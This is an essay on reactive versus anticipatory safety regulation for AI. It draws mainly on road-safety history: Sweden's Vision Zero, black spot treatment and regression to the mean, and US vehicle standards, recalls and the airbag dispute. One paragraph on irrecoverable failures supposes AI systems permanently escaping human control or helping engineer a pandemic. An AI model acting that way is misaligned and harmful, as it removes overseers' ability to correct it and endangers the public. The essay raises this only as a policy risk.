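# Reactive and anticipatory safety regulation for AI, judged by the record of road safety policy

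## What reactive and anticipatory safety regimes are

Governments use safety regulation to try to keep an activity from killing or injuring people. Under a reactive regime, they regulate in response to recorded harm, to stop it from happening again. Under an anticipatory regime, a law or an authority requires protection before the harm has occurred. Road traffic offers a long record of both. When the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, published *Zero Road Deaths and Serious Injuries* (2016), crashes were killing about 1.25 million people a year worldwide. Governments now have to choose between the two regimes for artificial intelligence (AI). People who favour acting early often point to Vision Zero, the policy Sweden adopted in 1997 that no one should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic.

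A road authority acts reactively when it searches its crash records for a junction with more crashes than expected, known as a black spot, and rebuilds it. It rebuilds the junction only after people have been hurt there. The same authority acts in anticipation when it sets a 30 km/h limit on every street where cars mix with pedestrians, including streets where no car has ever hit anyone. For AI, a reactive rule might let a regulator order a company to correct or withdraw a chatbot whose advice had harmed users. An anticipatory rule might require a developer to test a new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to delay its release until safeguards were in place.

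The two regimes differ in what triggers them, but both can draw on past harm. A 30 km/h limit is based on studies of people struck by cars at various speeds. An engineer can foresee a death on a quiet street because many people have died on other streets. A developer who tests whether a model can help with weapons has far less past harm to study. Anticipating harm is therefore easier on the roads than in some of the AI cases where people now propose it.

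### Timing, aim and responsibility

People who disagree about whether regulation should be reactive or anticipatory usually also disagree about its aim and about who is responsible for safety. The aim may be zero deaths, or the level at which further safety costs more than it is worth. Responsibility may fall on a system's users or on system designers, meaning anyone who shapes the system, such as a road authority, a car maker or an AI developer.

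These choices can be made independently, and road policy includes most of the combinations. A driving test is anticipatory, because it applies before the learner has hurt anyone, but it puts the burden on the user. Recalling cars after a defect has injured people is reactive and puts the burden on the designer. A ministry that adopts a crash-test standard only if the expected benefits exceed the costs is acting early and putting the burden on designers, but it is not aiming for zero deaths. An authority could also commit to zero deaths and pursue that goal reactively, by rebuilding each place where somebody dies.

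The International Transport Forum contrasts Sweden's approach with traditional road safety policy, which it describes as reacting to incidents, aiming to reduce deaths and serious injuries, and holding individual road users ultimately responsible. Sweden's approach treats risk proactively, aims for zero deaths and serious injuries, and shares responsibility between individuals and system designers. *Vision Zero policy innovation*, a set of slides by Matts-Åke Belin from the Swedish agency that leads the work, describes the older aim more bluntly as an "optimum number of fatalities".

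Sweden adopted the three positions together, so a fall in road deaths after 1997 could not by itself show that early action was responsible. Much of the improvement might have come from moving responsibility to road engineers or from the ambition of the target. Anyone who cites Vision Zero in support of anticipatory AI regulation has to say which of the three positions their argument relies on.

The Swedish position on responsibility was more radical than the phrase "shared responsibility" suggests. Road users still had to obey the rules, but if they failed to, the designers had to find a new solution. Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues (2025) write in *Nullvisjonen og Safe System*, a review for the Norwegian road authority, that designers are supposed to build the road system so that even a driver who knowingly speeds survives the crash. In his doctoral thesis, Belin found that Swedish legislators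 had put the designers' ultimate responsibility into formal law only minimally. It has worked mainly as a political and professional commitment, which is weaker than a legal duty with penalties.

### How Vision Zero began

Claes Tingvall gives the fullest first-hand account in *Vision Zero*, a chapter of recollections that he says could not be objective because he was one of the initiators. He had come to the Swedish Road Administration from research and had just become its director of traffic safety when Ines Uusmann, the minister responsible for transport, made her yearly visit on 26 January 1995. She asked how many road deaths Sweden should have as its long-term target, and he answered "zero".

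The answer conflicted with how the agency worked. Its planners weighed safety against mobility and economic benefit and expected each safety investment to cover its cost. Uusmann had a background in occupational safety, where an employer may not trade a worker's life for efficiency, and Tingvall made that comparison to her. She said she wanted to hear more. By Tingvall's account, that response protected the idea for as long as she stayed in office. The same evening, the head of the agency told him that a traffic safety director who talked about zero would not be expected to last long.

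Tingvall says there was no plan at the start, or even a well-developed idea. Shortly before the minister's visit, he had happened on a colleague's presentation of a study on roundabouts. The study found that replacing a conventional intersection with a roundabout cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90%, while crashes with only minor injuries hardly changed. He concluded that the road builder had great influence over who died, and that a measure could save lives without preventing many crashes. Later in 1995 he presented the new thinking at Sweden's annual traffic safety conference, in front of his superiors, without clearing it with them first.

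The formal steps followed quickly. Inquiries by the road agency and its partners fed into a ministry memorandum in 1997 and then a government bill, according to *Origin and Background Vision Zero*, the official history from the agency's successor, the Swedish Transport Administration. *Vision Zero 20 years* (Lindberg, 2017), an anniversary book published by an engineering consultancy, dates the bill to 22 May 1997 and notes strong criticism from the national transport research institute and the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Tingvall recalls the research institute objecting that Vision Zero would use society's resources poorly because it abandoned the balance between goals. He also recalls that the sentence making designers answerable for users' failures was in the draft on some days and not on others.

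Parliament approved the policy in October 1997. The official history records a large majority, and Tingvall remembers every party supporting it, one with a minor alteration, though he is not sure all the members understood what they were deciding. According to a later Swedish Government bill, parliament set the long-term goal that no one should die or be seriously injured in road traffic, and decided that the design and function of the road system should meet the demands of that goal.

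### Vision Zero, Sustainable Safety and the Safe System

The Netherlands adopted a similar approach before Sweden. In 1990 the Dutch government asked SWOV, the national institute for road safety research, for a long-term concept of a drastically safer road system, because the country seemed likely to miss its casualty targets under existing policy. The resulting approach, Sustainable Safety, was launched in 1992. It took its name and outlook from the United Nations' Brundtland Commission on sustainable development, and held that the present generation should not hand on a road system in which thousands of deaths a year are considered inevitable. SWOV's *Sustainable Road Safety* describes the approach as proactive because it designs the traffic environment to rule out serious crashes and to limit the consequences of those that still happen.

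The Dutch and Swedish programmes have the same timing, and both move responsibility towards designers, but to different degrees. Nævestad and colleagues judge the Dutch programme, Sustainable Safety, less radical in this respect. It aimed to make safety depend as little as possible on the decisions of individual road users, but users were still expected to have education and information and, where necessary, to accept control.

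The term "Safe System" came later, as a less provocative name for Vision Zero. Tingvall moved to Australia in 1998 to run a research centre in Melbourne. He presented Vision Zero to the chief executive of VicRoads, the road authority of the state of Victoria, who, in Tingvall's words, "immediately hated the whole idea". Eric Howard, the authority's director of traffic safety, or someone on his staff, then came up with the new name. International bodies such as the World Health Organization and the World Bank adopted it, and it now also covers the Dutch programme, which predates the name.

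Tingvall treats Vision Zero and Safe System as synonyms. Nævestad and colleagues report a more helpful usage from current international practice, in which Vision Zero is the goal and Safe System is the method for reaching it. The method involves designing roads and vehicles and setting speeds so that human error does not cause death or serious injury. The International Transport Forum bases it on four principles. People make mistakes that lead to crashes. The body can take only limited force before it is harmed. Those who design, manage and use roads and vehicles share responsibility with those who provide care after a crash. Every part of the system needs strengthening, so that if one part fails, the others still protect the road user. Nævestad and colleagues trace the last principle to research on high-risk organisations and workplace safety, and do not find it in the original Swedish formulation.

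Countries can use the same name for different policies. Norway adopted its own Vision Zero in 2001. Under its action plan for 2006–2009, the authorities were to protect people from the fatal consequences of unconscious mistakes, while road users were responsible for avoiding deliberate violations. Nævestad and colleagues suggest that Norway's many lightly used county roads may help explain the authorities' narrower duty, since it would be unrealistic to make all of them safe for drivers who deliberately break the rules. Their review of 106 studies also found that local officials often have to work out for themselves what a Safe System requires in practice.

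### Why real policies are mixed

The contrast in the International Transport Forum's table is sharper than the history in the same report supports, and the report was written to promote the Safe System. By the end of the 1970s, high-income countries had introduced speed limits, compulsory seat belts and helmets, new standards of road design and larger motorway networks. All of these protect people who have not yet crashed. The report counts them as elements of a Safe System and credits them with large initial reductions in deaths, after which progress slowed. Conventional policy was therefore partly anticipatory well before 1997. According to the report, policymakers still lacked a combined approach and a willingness to look beyond the behaviour of road users.

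Vision Zero relies heavily on investigating deaths. The Swedish Transport Administration has studied every fatal road accident in depth since 1997 to establish what happened before, during and after the crash and what could have prevented it, according to its *Data Collection*. Its *Vision Zero and ways to work* names these studies as one of Sweden's two sources of knowledge about road deaths, alongside a national database of accidents and injuries. Tingvall wanted the investigators to ask what the road agency could have done to save each life, and he had them present the findings to its regional directors. Like any reactive procedure, this one begins with a death, but the lesson can apply to every similar road in the country as well as to the place where the person died.

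A 1995 crash on the E4 motorway in Stockholm shows that when regulators act and whom they hold responsible are separate questions. A car aquaplaned into the concrete foundation of a lamp post and was crushed, killing five young people. According to Lindberg, the regional director planned to install an identical foundation because he blamed the driver and thought removing the foundation would look like an admission of guilt. Tingvall objected, and the agency dropped the plan. Both men were responding to deaths that had already happened, but they disagreed about who was responsible, and only someone who blamed the road would think of changing it.

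Even the measure most closely tied to Vision Zero, the 2+1 road, was first used on a road with a bad safety record. A 2+1 road has alternating stretches of one and two lanes in each direction, with a barrier down the middle to prevent head-on collisions. The Road Administration opened its first in June 1998 on a section of the E4 north of Gävle where, Lindberg reports, 21 people had died in the previous eight years. An official choosing roads by their crash records might well have picked the same section. The agency took the anticipatory step afterwards, when it began to plan the design for many more roads.

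In practice, governments also mix the aim of zero with other aims. Tingvall complains that Swedish politicians still set speed limits partly for mobility and time savings, which Vision Zero was meant to rule out. A government can sincerely hold the goal and still make the trade-offs it forbids, so the adoption of Vision Zero is a poor guide to what a country does on its roads.

### AI harms that recur and failures that might not be recoverable

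In AI, the developers of frontier models make the design choices with the widest effects. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and developers train them on very large amounts of text and other data. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and, when a company connects it to other programs, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Other firms build products on it, so a flaw in the model can appear in many products at once. A developer knows much less about how a model will be used than a road engineer knows about the traffic a new road will carry. The developer cannot list every future use, and often learns what a model can do only by testing it after training.

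Many of the harms that AI systems cause or could cause are limited in scale and happen repeatedly. A chatbot may give a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, a hiring program may reject qualified applicants because of their sex, or a driverless car may hit a cyclist. Such an event can be fatal, and the victim's loss cannot be undone. But courts, regulators and engineers are still there afterwards, and similar events happen often enough for them to count cases, find a common cause and check whether a remedy works. These harms resemble road crashes closely enough for the record of road safety policy to be a useful guide.

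An irrecoverable failure is one so severe that society cannot correct its mistake afterwards. Researchers worry about cases such as a pandemic engineered with an AI model's help that kills a large part of humanity, or AI systems that permanently escape human control. Neither has happened, and informed people disagree widely about how likely they are. If one did occur, a regime that waits for recorded harm would act too late.

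The distinction depends on whether society can correct its course, not on the number of deaths. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, but the harm is recoverable because engineers can rebuild the roads and legislators can change the rules after each year's deaths. The two categories do not cover every case. An AI system might cause a single large accident of a kind nobody had seen before, such as a regional power failure, that society could still repair. Investigators would then have one case to learn from, while road engineers have thousands.

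## Treating places where crashes have clustered

Black spot treatment, which means rebuilding places with a bad crash record, is the clearest example of reactive regulation in road safety. Authorities adopted it partly because they could not predict from a design how safe a road would be. The Norwegian road safety researcher Rune Elvik argues in *Can evolutionary theory explain the slow development of knowledge* (2017) that engineers still cannot predict this reliably. For example, several recent American studies found more crashes on tighter curves, but their estimates of the increase differ considerably for radii below about 200 metres.

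### From crash records to a rebuilt junction

*State-of-the-art approaches to road accident black spot management and safety analysis* (Elvik, 2007) sets out the usual steps. The authority first collects data on crashes and traffic, then looks for clusters. Norway's official definition of a black spot at the time was any stretch of up to 100 metres with at least four injury crashes in five years. *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic*, by De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues, describes the points system used by the government of Flanders, in Belgium. Officials took every location with at least three injury crashes between 1997 and 1999 and gave it one point for each person slightly injured, three for each person seriously injured and five for each death. The 809 locations with 15 points or more were listed as black spots.

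Analysts then study the crashes at each site, and usually visit it, to look for a pattern, such as several pedestrians hit on a wet surface, and for a cause that engineers can treat. If they find a treatable cause, the authority ranks the site against others, pays for the work, and later compares the number of crashes before and after it. If they don't, they should class the site as a false black spot and leave it alone. Vehicle recalls follow much the same process, but they deal with a defective part instead of a site.

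Some authorities have shortened the procedure by using accident warrants, which set the number of recorded crashes that justifies a particular remedy. The American manual of road signs and signals contains several. Under the 2009 edition, which Elvik quotes, engineers were to consider a yield or stop sign at a junction with five or more failure-to-yield crashes in three years, or three or more in two years.

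Elvik objects that five crashes may be normal at a busy junction and far too many at a quiet one. The 2009 manual listed traffic volume among the things engineers should consider, but it did not adjust the crash threshold for it. He also objects that a junction may reach the threshold through bad luck. Crashes will then probably fall after the sign goes up, even if the sign does nothing, and the engineer will credit the sign. Elvik calls this a "permanent learning trap", because the rule will seem to work each time somebody applies it.

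There was little evidence for the thresholds. NCUTCD (2016), the committee that proposes changes to the manual, noted that no research had tested the crash numbers since 1971. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has since replaced them with figures from a research project. Under FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), engineers should consider a stop sign on the minor road at a four-way junction after three relevant crashes in 12 months or six in 36 months. Chance can still strongly affect a 12-month count. If a junction averages one such crash a year and the crashes arrive at random, it will record three or more in about one year out of twelve. For stop signs on every approach, however, meeting a warrant is not conclusive under the manual, and engineers should study the junction first.

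### Regression to the mean

A place with an unusually high crash count tends to have a lower one later, even if nobody has done anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A high count reflects both the underlying danger and bad luck, and the bad luck usually does not last.

Elvik illustrates it with the records of 142 drivers at PUTCO, a South African bus company. The drivers had 162 accidents in one period and 154 in the next. In the first period, the mean was 1.141 accidents per driver and the variance, which measures how widely the drivers' counts were spread, was 1.346. If every driver had faced the same risk and accidents had happened at random, the variance would have been about equal to the mean. Dividing the mean by the variance gives 0.848, so about 85% of the variation between drivers was due to chance and about 15% came from real differences in risk.

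A driver's own record therefore deserves a weight of only about 15% in a forecast, and the average for all drivers deserves the rest. If X is the number of accidents a driver had in the first period, the forecast for the second is:

(1.141 / 1.346) × 1.141 + (1 − 1.141 / 1.346) × X

Sixteen drivers had three accidents each in the first period, 48 in all. The formula predicts 0.967 + 0.457, or about 1.42, accidents for each of them in the second. That makes 22.8 for the group, or 21.7 after scaling by 154/162 to account for a slight fall in accidents across the whole company. The sixteen drivers had 27 accidents, 44% fewer than before. The formula, which assumes that no driver's underlying risk changed, predicted an even larger fall, but the gap between 27 and 21.7 is small enough to be due to chance. The 52 drivers who had no accidents in the first period had 47 in the second, against a forecast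 of 47.8.

Lynette Shaw and Herbert Sichel, who published the data in 1971, had looked at the same figures and dismissed chance as the explanation. The drivers' personnel files showed that sudden improvements usually coincided with disciplinary action. But managers discipline drivers after a bad spell, when their records are most likely to improve anyway.

### Telling a dangerous place from an unlucky one

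A road authority that chooses sites by their crash counts has the same difficulty. In his 2007 report, Elvik simulated 1,000 sites, so he knew each site's long-run average number of crashes. He defined the 50 most dangerous, with an average of four crashes per period, as the true black spots. An authority that picked every site with four or more recorded crashes would have listed 66 sites, including only 28 of the 50 true black spots. Lowering the threshold to two crashes would have caught 45 of them, but would also have listed 127 sites that were not true black spots.

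The term "false alarm" is a little harsh here, because 36 of the 38 wrongly listed sites in the first case had a long-run average of three crashes, nearly four times the average for all 1,000 sites. An authority working from crash counts would still have sent its engineers mostly to dangerous places. But it would have badly misjudged how dangerous they were, and therefore how much its work had achieved.

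In principle, the analysts' site study should screen out places that were only unlucky. One common criterion is that a true black spot has a dominant type of crash. Elvik tested this on 700 one-kilometre sections of Norwegian road that had at least four injury crashes in four years. A single type made up 60% or more of the crashes on 292 sections, but he calculated that chance alone would produce about 138 such sections. Over the next four years, crashes fell by 22% on the sections with a dominant type and by 26% on the others. If a dominant type were a good sign of lasting danger, the difference between the two groups should have been larger.

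Inspectors' expectations make the problem worse. Elvik cites two Swedish researchers, Ulf Brüde and Jörgen Larsson, who observed in 1982 that inspectors can nearly always find some deficiency at a site, particularly when they know that many crashes have happened there. Elvik proposes showing analysts a suspected black spot alongside a similar site with a good record, without telling them which is which. Flanders has drawn up a new list of dangerous points every year since 2018, and its Court of Audit recommended giving priority to those that appear more than once, according to Belga's *Despite ambitious plans, Flanders never achieves objectives to reduce traffic casualties*. This would be a cruder safeguard, based on the fact that chance alone is less likely to put a place on the list twice.

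### What the evaluations found

For decades, researchers evaluated black spot treatment by comparing crashes before and after the work. Elvik found no study from before 1977 that controlled for regression to the mean. He sorted the evaluations by whether they controlled for this and three other factors that can distort the comparison: changes in traffic volume, the general trend in crashes, and accident migration, which is a shift of crashes from the treated site to places nearby.

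| What the researchers controlled for | Change in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −55% |
| Traffic volume | −39% |
| Trend | −27% |
| Regression to the mean | −26% |
| Trend and traffic volume | −33% |
| Trend and regression to the mean | −17% |
| Trend and migration | −2% |
| Trend, regression to the mean and migration | 0% |

Elvik concludes that black spot treatment, once the model of a scientific approach to accident prevention, is now "in ruins". His figures undermine the old claims of a 55% reduction in accidents, but they are weaker evidence that treatment does nothing. Each row combines different studies of different places, so some of the differences between rows may not be due to what the studies controlled for. The estimated effect also falls to zero only when studies control for accident migration as well. Those that controlled for just trend and regression to the mean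 still found a 17% reduction.

Migration is the least settled of the four. The *Road Safety Manual* from PIARC, the World Road Association, describes a continuing controversy over whether it exists. The first researchers to report it, in 1984, found about 9% more crashes in the areas around treated sites. Drivers may become less careful after leaving an improved junction, or the work may divert traffic to other roads. PIARC knows of no established way to estimate the effect for a particular site.

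Researchers have also found ways to measure regression to the mean. PIARC reports a 1998 study by Mountain, Maher and Fawaz of more than 900 sites with 13,612 crashes. They used the delay between an authority's choosing a site and starting work on it. Because nothing had changed at the site during that time, they could attribute any fall in crashes to regression to the mean. The simple comparison gave a reduction of 43%, of which 20 percentage points were regression and 23 were the effect of treatment. The correction lowered the estimated effect of mini-roundabouts only from 68% to 65%, but it lowered that of street lighting from 27% to 5%.

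Many researchers now prefer the empirical Bayes method, which Ezra Hauer developed for road safety. It extends the reasoning of the bus-driver formula by replacing a single average with a statistical model of similar sites. In one of Elvik's examples, the model predicts 6.45 crashes for a site that has recorded 15. The method weights the prediction at 0.32 and the record at 0.68, giving an estimate of 12.3. The evaluator then measures the treatment against 12.3 crashes instead of 15.

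*Safety effects of an extensive black spot treatment programme in Flanders-Belgium* (De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to 134 junctions that the Flemish government had rebuilt between 2004 and 2007. Injury crashes fell by 24–27% more than they would have without the work, and crashes with deaths or serious injuries by 46–57%. The researchers left out the crashes of 1997–1999, which had put the junctions on the list. To allow for the general trend, they compared crashes at the rebuilt junctions with those at 211 listed junctions still awaiting work and, separately, with all injury crashes in Flanders.

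*Evaluation of the National Black Spot Program* (2012), by the Australian government research bureau BITRE, examined 1,599 projects. De Pauw and colleagues report that it found a 30% reduction in crashes involving death or injury, after controlling for trend and regression to the mean.

Three large evaluations, using different methods to remove regression to the mean, thus found reductions in injury crashes of between 23% and 30%. Elvik's 2017 paper discusses none of them, and their results make "in ruins" seem too strong. The better estimate is a reduction of about a quarter at the treated sites, roughly half of what a simple comparison used to show.

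The gain to the road network as a whole is less clear. De Pauw and colleagues counted crashes within 100 metres of each junction and did not control for crash migration, so they would have missed any crashes that moved further away. They also excluded 160 sites where the government had planned little or no work, so their figures apply to substantial rebuilding and not to every place on the list.

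A randomised trial, in which officials drew lots to decide which dangerous junctions to rebuild first, would settle more of this because luck would affect both groups equally. Authorities rarely agree to such trials because they find it hard to justify leaving a known danger untreated. Elvik (2021), in *Why are there so few experimental road safety evaluation studies*, notes that most of the few experiments on road safety measures of any kind have found no effect. That is a reason to be cautious about the estimate of a quarter.

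Corrections can also understate a treatment's effect. Elvik constructed an example in which treatment truly cut crashes by 21%. A simple before-and-after comparison put the reduction at 43%, a comparison with untreated black spots at 4%, and the empirical Bayes method at 14%. The comparison with untreated sites gave too low a figure because analysts had chosen the more dangerous places for treatment. The bad records of the remaining sites owed more to luck, so those sites improved more without treatment. *The use of low-level theory to guide the interpretation of road safety* (Elvik and Høye, 2022) warns against discarding every badly controlled study. Elvik and Høye tested ten predictions about how the effect of road lighting should vary if it were real. Most of the predictions held, and they concluded that the studies mainly showed the effect of the lighting.

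### Early preventive design had little evidence behind it

Reactive measures did not stop road deaths from rising in most highly motorised countries between about 1945 and 1970. In 1970 two Swedes, S. O. Gunnarsson and S. Lindström, published the SCAFT principles, a set of rules for building safe roads from the start. Under these principles, planners should locate homes, workplaces and other activities to minimise traffic and crossing points, and separate pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles. They should also divide roads by function, with motorways for long journeys and access roads, preferably closed to through traffic, for local ones. The Scandinavian countries soon wrote these principles into their design standards.

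Elvik is as critical of this anticipatory programme as he is of black spot treatment. Gunnarsson and Lindström's book cited only twenty works, three of which were not research reports, and offered hardly any evidence that the principles reduced crashes. It also left out the possibility that people adapt their behaviour. Someone crossing a confusing street may take more care, so simplifying the street may improve safety less than its designer expects.

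Elvik tested the principles on crash data from 16 districts of Oslo for 1971–75. Districts with more complicated street layouts did not have more pedestrian and cyclist accidents on their local streets, which is consistent with people adapting to the layouts. Separate paths for walking and cycling made no detectable difference. His estimates imply roughly half as many pedestrian and cyclist accidents inside districts that closed local streets to through traffic, although the number on the surrounding main roads may have risen. Sixteen districts are too few to settle much, but the results suggest that one of the principles was sound and that the people who wrote them had no good way of knowing which one.

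People have since repeated the old mistake with shared space, a design that removes kerbs, signs and lane markings so that everyone mixes at low speed. Elvik reports that nearly all the evaluations of shared space are simple before-and-after comparisons by its advocates. He endorses Hauer's 1989 demand that evaluation be separate from implementation.

Road authorities had thousands of crashes to learn from and many similar sites to compare, yet for decades they overestimated what their treatments achieved. They could have found the error in their data, but only by estimating how many crashes would have happened without the treatments. A regulator that steps in when reports of AI incidents peak will need the same kind of estimate, because the reports may well fall afterwards regardless of what it does.

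## Vehicle standards and recalls in the United States

A car maker builds the same design many thousands of times, so a regulator can require a safety device in every new car at once, without searching for dangerous places one by one. In 1966 the United States gave a federal agency this power. Within twenty years the agency was relying mainly on recalls of defective cars.

### The 1966 Act

In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car makers of selling needlessly dangerous designs, most famously the Chevrolet Corvair. He also attacked the government for safety standards so lax that, according to an ABC 17 News retrospective, drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle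 Safety Act unanimously later that year.

In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe the thinking behind the Act. Police campaigns and driver education had failed to stop the deaths, and the industry believed that safety did not sell. Reformers therefore assumed that crashes would happen and concentrated on the "second collision", when the occupant hits the inside of the car. Tingvall reached a similar view of road design in Sweden thirty years later.

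Congress told the new agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to set standards for all new cars and to treat cost as secondary. The agency could require devices that manufacturers had no plans to develop. Congress added the power to oversee recalls almost as an afterthought, because reformers knew that broken parts caused few crashes.

### How the agency makes a standard

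Under the Act, a standard must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and use objective terms. The agency's engineers study a hazard and devise a test that a car must pass. The agency then publishes a proposal, takes comments from manufacturers and the public, and estimates the costs and benefits. The White House budget office reviews major rules and can send them back. After the agency publishes the final rule, manufacturers have time to redesign their cars, and they certify for themselves that the cars comply.

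Opponents can challenge a new vehicle safety standard in a federal appeals court before any manufacturer has tried to comply with it. The judges ask whether the agency that issued the standard acted arbitrarily. The agency must have examined the relevant data and shown a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It therefore has to justify requiring a device that may still be rare, using whatever evidence exists at the time.

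A recent standard on stability control for heavy vehicles took just over three years from proposal to final rule, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Negotiated Rulemaking*. In 2016 the head of NHTSA told a Senate committee that other rules had taken six, eight and ten years. The benefits arrive even later because drivers replace their cars slowly; in 2014 the average American car or light truck was 11.4 years old.

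### How a recall is made

A recall begins after a part fails. Mashaw and Harfst report that the agency receives more than 45,000 complaints a year, and that manufacturers must send it quarterly reports on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect has five days to notify the agency and, since 1974, has also had to offer a free repair. If the manufacturer does nothing, the agency can investigate, order a recall and ask a court to enforce the order.

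The agency needs much less proof for a recall than for a standard. In several cases in the 1970s, courts accepted that the agency need only show more than a trivial number of failures in a part that matters for safety. It does not have to explain the failures, show that they hurt anyone, or show that the benefits of a recall exceed the costs. Even failures that owners cause by overloading a vehicle can count, if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. Manufacturers rarely fight, partly because a court case brings more bad publicity. Allan Kam, a former enforcement lawyer at the agency, said in 2001 that "the manufacturer blinks first" in a confrontation over a defect.

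A recall can begin within days of a manufacturer admitting a defect, but the admission may take much longer. General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch in 2014, about ten years after its engineers first came across the fault.

A failed part is enough to justify a recall, so a recall can come before anyone has been hurt. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, has acknowledged that the vast majority of recalls involve no deaths or injuries. Many recalls therefore respond to near misses, which makes them less purely reactive than black spot treatment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had hardly any standards for driverless cars in 2016, but it reminded developers that year that its recall power covered those cars too.

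But the agency cannot use a recall to demand improvements to cars in general. In the 1980s it tried to make General Motors recall its "X-cars", alleging that their rear wheels locked too early under braking. An appeals court rejected the case in 1988 because the agency had found no broken part and the cars did no worse than comparable models from other manufacturers. The court held that the agency had to write a standard if it wanted better brakes on all cars.

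### The airbag dispute

The agency's first seat belt standard, in 1967, required belts in every new car, but few people wore them. The agency therefore turned to "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant. These were the airbag and the automatic belt, which was attached to the door and closed around the occupant. The Supreme Court later reviewed the dispute in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, where Justice White (1983) counted about sixty official notices on the subject.

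The agency proposed passive restraints in 1969. In 1972 it required them for front-seat occupants of cars built after 15 August 1975. Chrysler and other manufacturers sued. An appeals court agreed that the agency could require the devices but held that its test was not objective because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough.

The ruling left in place an interim option, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Most manufacturers chose it for their 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Safety campaigners estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress barred the agency from requiring them and gave itself a veto over future rules on passive restraints.

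Successive transport secretaries then reversed one another. In 1976 William Coleman found passive restraints feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist, and proposed a trial in up to 500,000 cars instead. In 1977 Brock Adams dropped the trial and ordered passive restraints in all new cars by model year 1984. The agency estimated that they could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In February 1981, under President Reagan, Andrew Lewis reopened the question, citing the industry's economic difficulties, and the agency rescinded the rule that year. By then manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars. Occupants could detach most of these belts permanently, so the agency argued that the rule might cost $1 billion and achieve little.

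Insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them on 24 June 1983. All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily because, if detachable belts were the problem, it should at least have considered requiring airbags. The Court also held that the agency had to justify repealing a standard just as it had to justify making one.

In 1984 the next secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a new rule that phased in passive restraints over four years from 1 September 1986, according to a later Justice Department court filing. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989. Manufacturers lobbied for such laws to escape the rule. Safety campaigners also wanted belt laws, but tried to have them worded so that they would not count towards the two-thirds. Many states passed laws, and the rule survived. Belt use rose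 from about 14% in 1983 to 88.5% in 2015.

Ford decided to comply by installing airbags, and the press began to report on drivers who walked away from serious crashes. Other manufacturers followed, and in 1991 Congress required airbags. Mashaw and Harfst believe that the long delay cost thousands of lives. The mandate also did some harm, because early passenger airbags killed a number of small children. Manufacturers redesigned the bags from the 1998 models onwards, so Congress's anticipatory rule needed a reactive correction.

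### Did the courts push the agency towards recalls?

Mashaw and Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that the courts made it hard for the agency to issue rules and easy for it to order recalls, and that the agency adapted. It lost six of the ten court cases over its standards between 1968 and 1978, but won several over recalls. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a device was practicable, but the agency was trying to require the device because few cars had it. Manufacturers could sue before a rule took effect, so nobody had yet gained that evidence by complying.

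Congress and the White House both pushed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration toward recalls. Congress strengthened the recall power in 1974, and the White House demanded cost-benefit analysis of standards but not of recalls. Inside the agency, lawyers and policy analysts gained power over safety engineers. By the agency's account, no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80, and to 147 million in 2011–15.

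Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed this account before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He agreed that the number of rules had fallen, from an average of 49 a year in 1967–76 to 19 a year in the following decade, but said the agency had still issued many rules. He added that opponents had challenged only about 2% of them in court, and that recalls had not increased after the agency lost cases over standards or won cases over defects.

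Mashaw and Harfst replied in 2017 that a count of rules doesn't show how little most of them required. According to a 2004 agency study, standards in force by 1974 and later improvements to two of them accounted for about 98% of the cost that standards had added to a 2001 car. In the thirty years after 1986, the agency's rules faced only seven court challenges, none from a major manufacturer. Mashaw and Harfst take this as a sign that the agency had stopped requiring anything the industry would fight.

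They make a good case that the agency became less ambitious, but a weaker one that the courts were the main cause. Congress banned the interlock because voters disliked it. Coleman suspended the airbag rule because he feared a public backlash, and Lewis reopened it to help the industry. The Supreme Court defended the rule in 1983. The agency's early pace is also a misleading baseline, since Congress had ordered it to base its first standards on existing ones. Some slowdown was likely once the agency had dealt with the easy cases.

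### What the standards achieved

In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, Kahane (2015) estimated for NHTSA that safety devices in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. He applied the results of the agency's evaluations of individual devices to the national record of fatal crashes. Those evaluations typically compared deaths in cars built just before and just after a model received the device.

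His worked example begins with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on or other frontal crashes between vehicles, in cars with 1960 technology. Steering columns that absorb energy would have cut the deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts would have cut the remainder by 42%, to 510, and airbags would have cut that by 25.3%, to 381. Kahane ran the calculation backwards. If 381 belted drivers died in cars with all three devices, the number who would have died without them is:

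381 / [(1 − 0.121) × (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.253)] ≈ 1,000

The devices therefore saved about 619 people. He removed the newest device first. A different order would give the same total but divide the credit differently. His estimates for 2012 were:

| Technology | Lives saved in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 |
| Frontal airbags | 2,930 |
| Energy-absorbing steering assemblies | 2,407 |
| Side-impact protection, including side airbags | 1,512 |
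| Electronic stability control | 1,362 |
| Safer instrument panels and interior padding | 1,350 |
| Stronger door locks, latches and hinges | 1,127 |
| Everything else | about 1,450 |
| Total | 27,621 |

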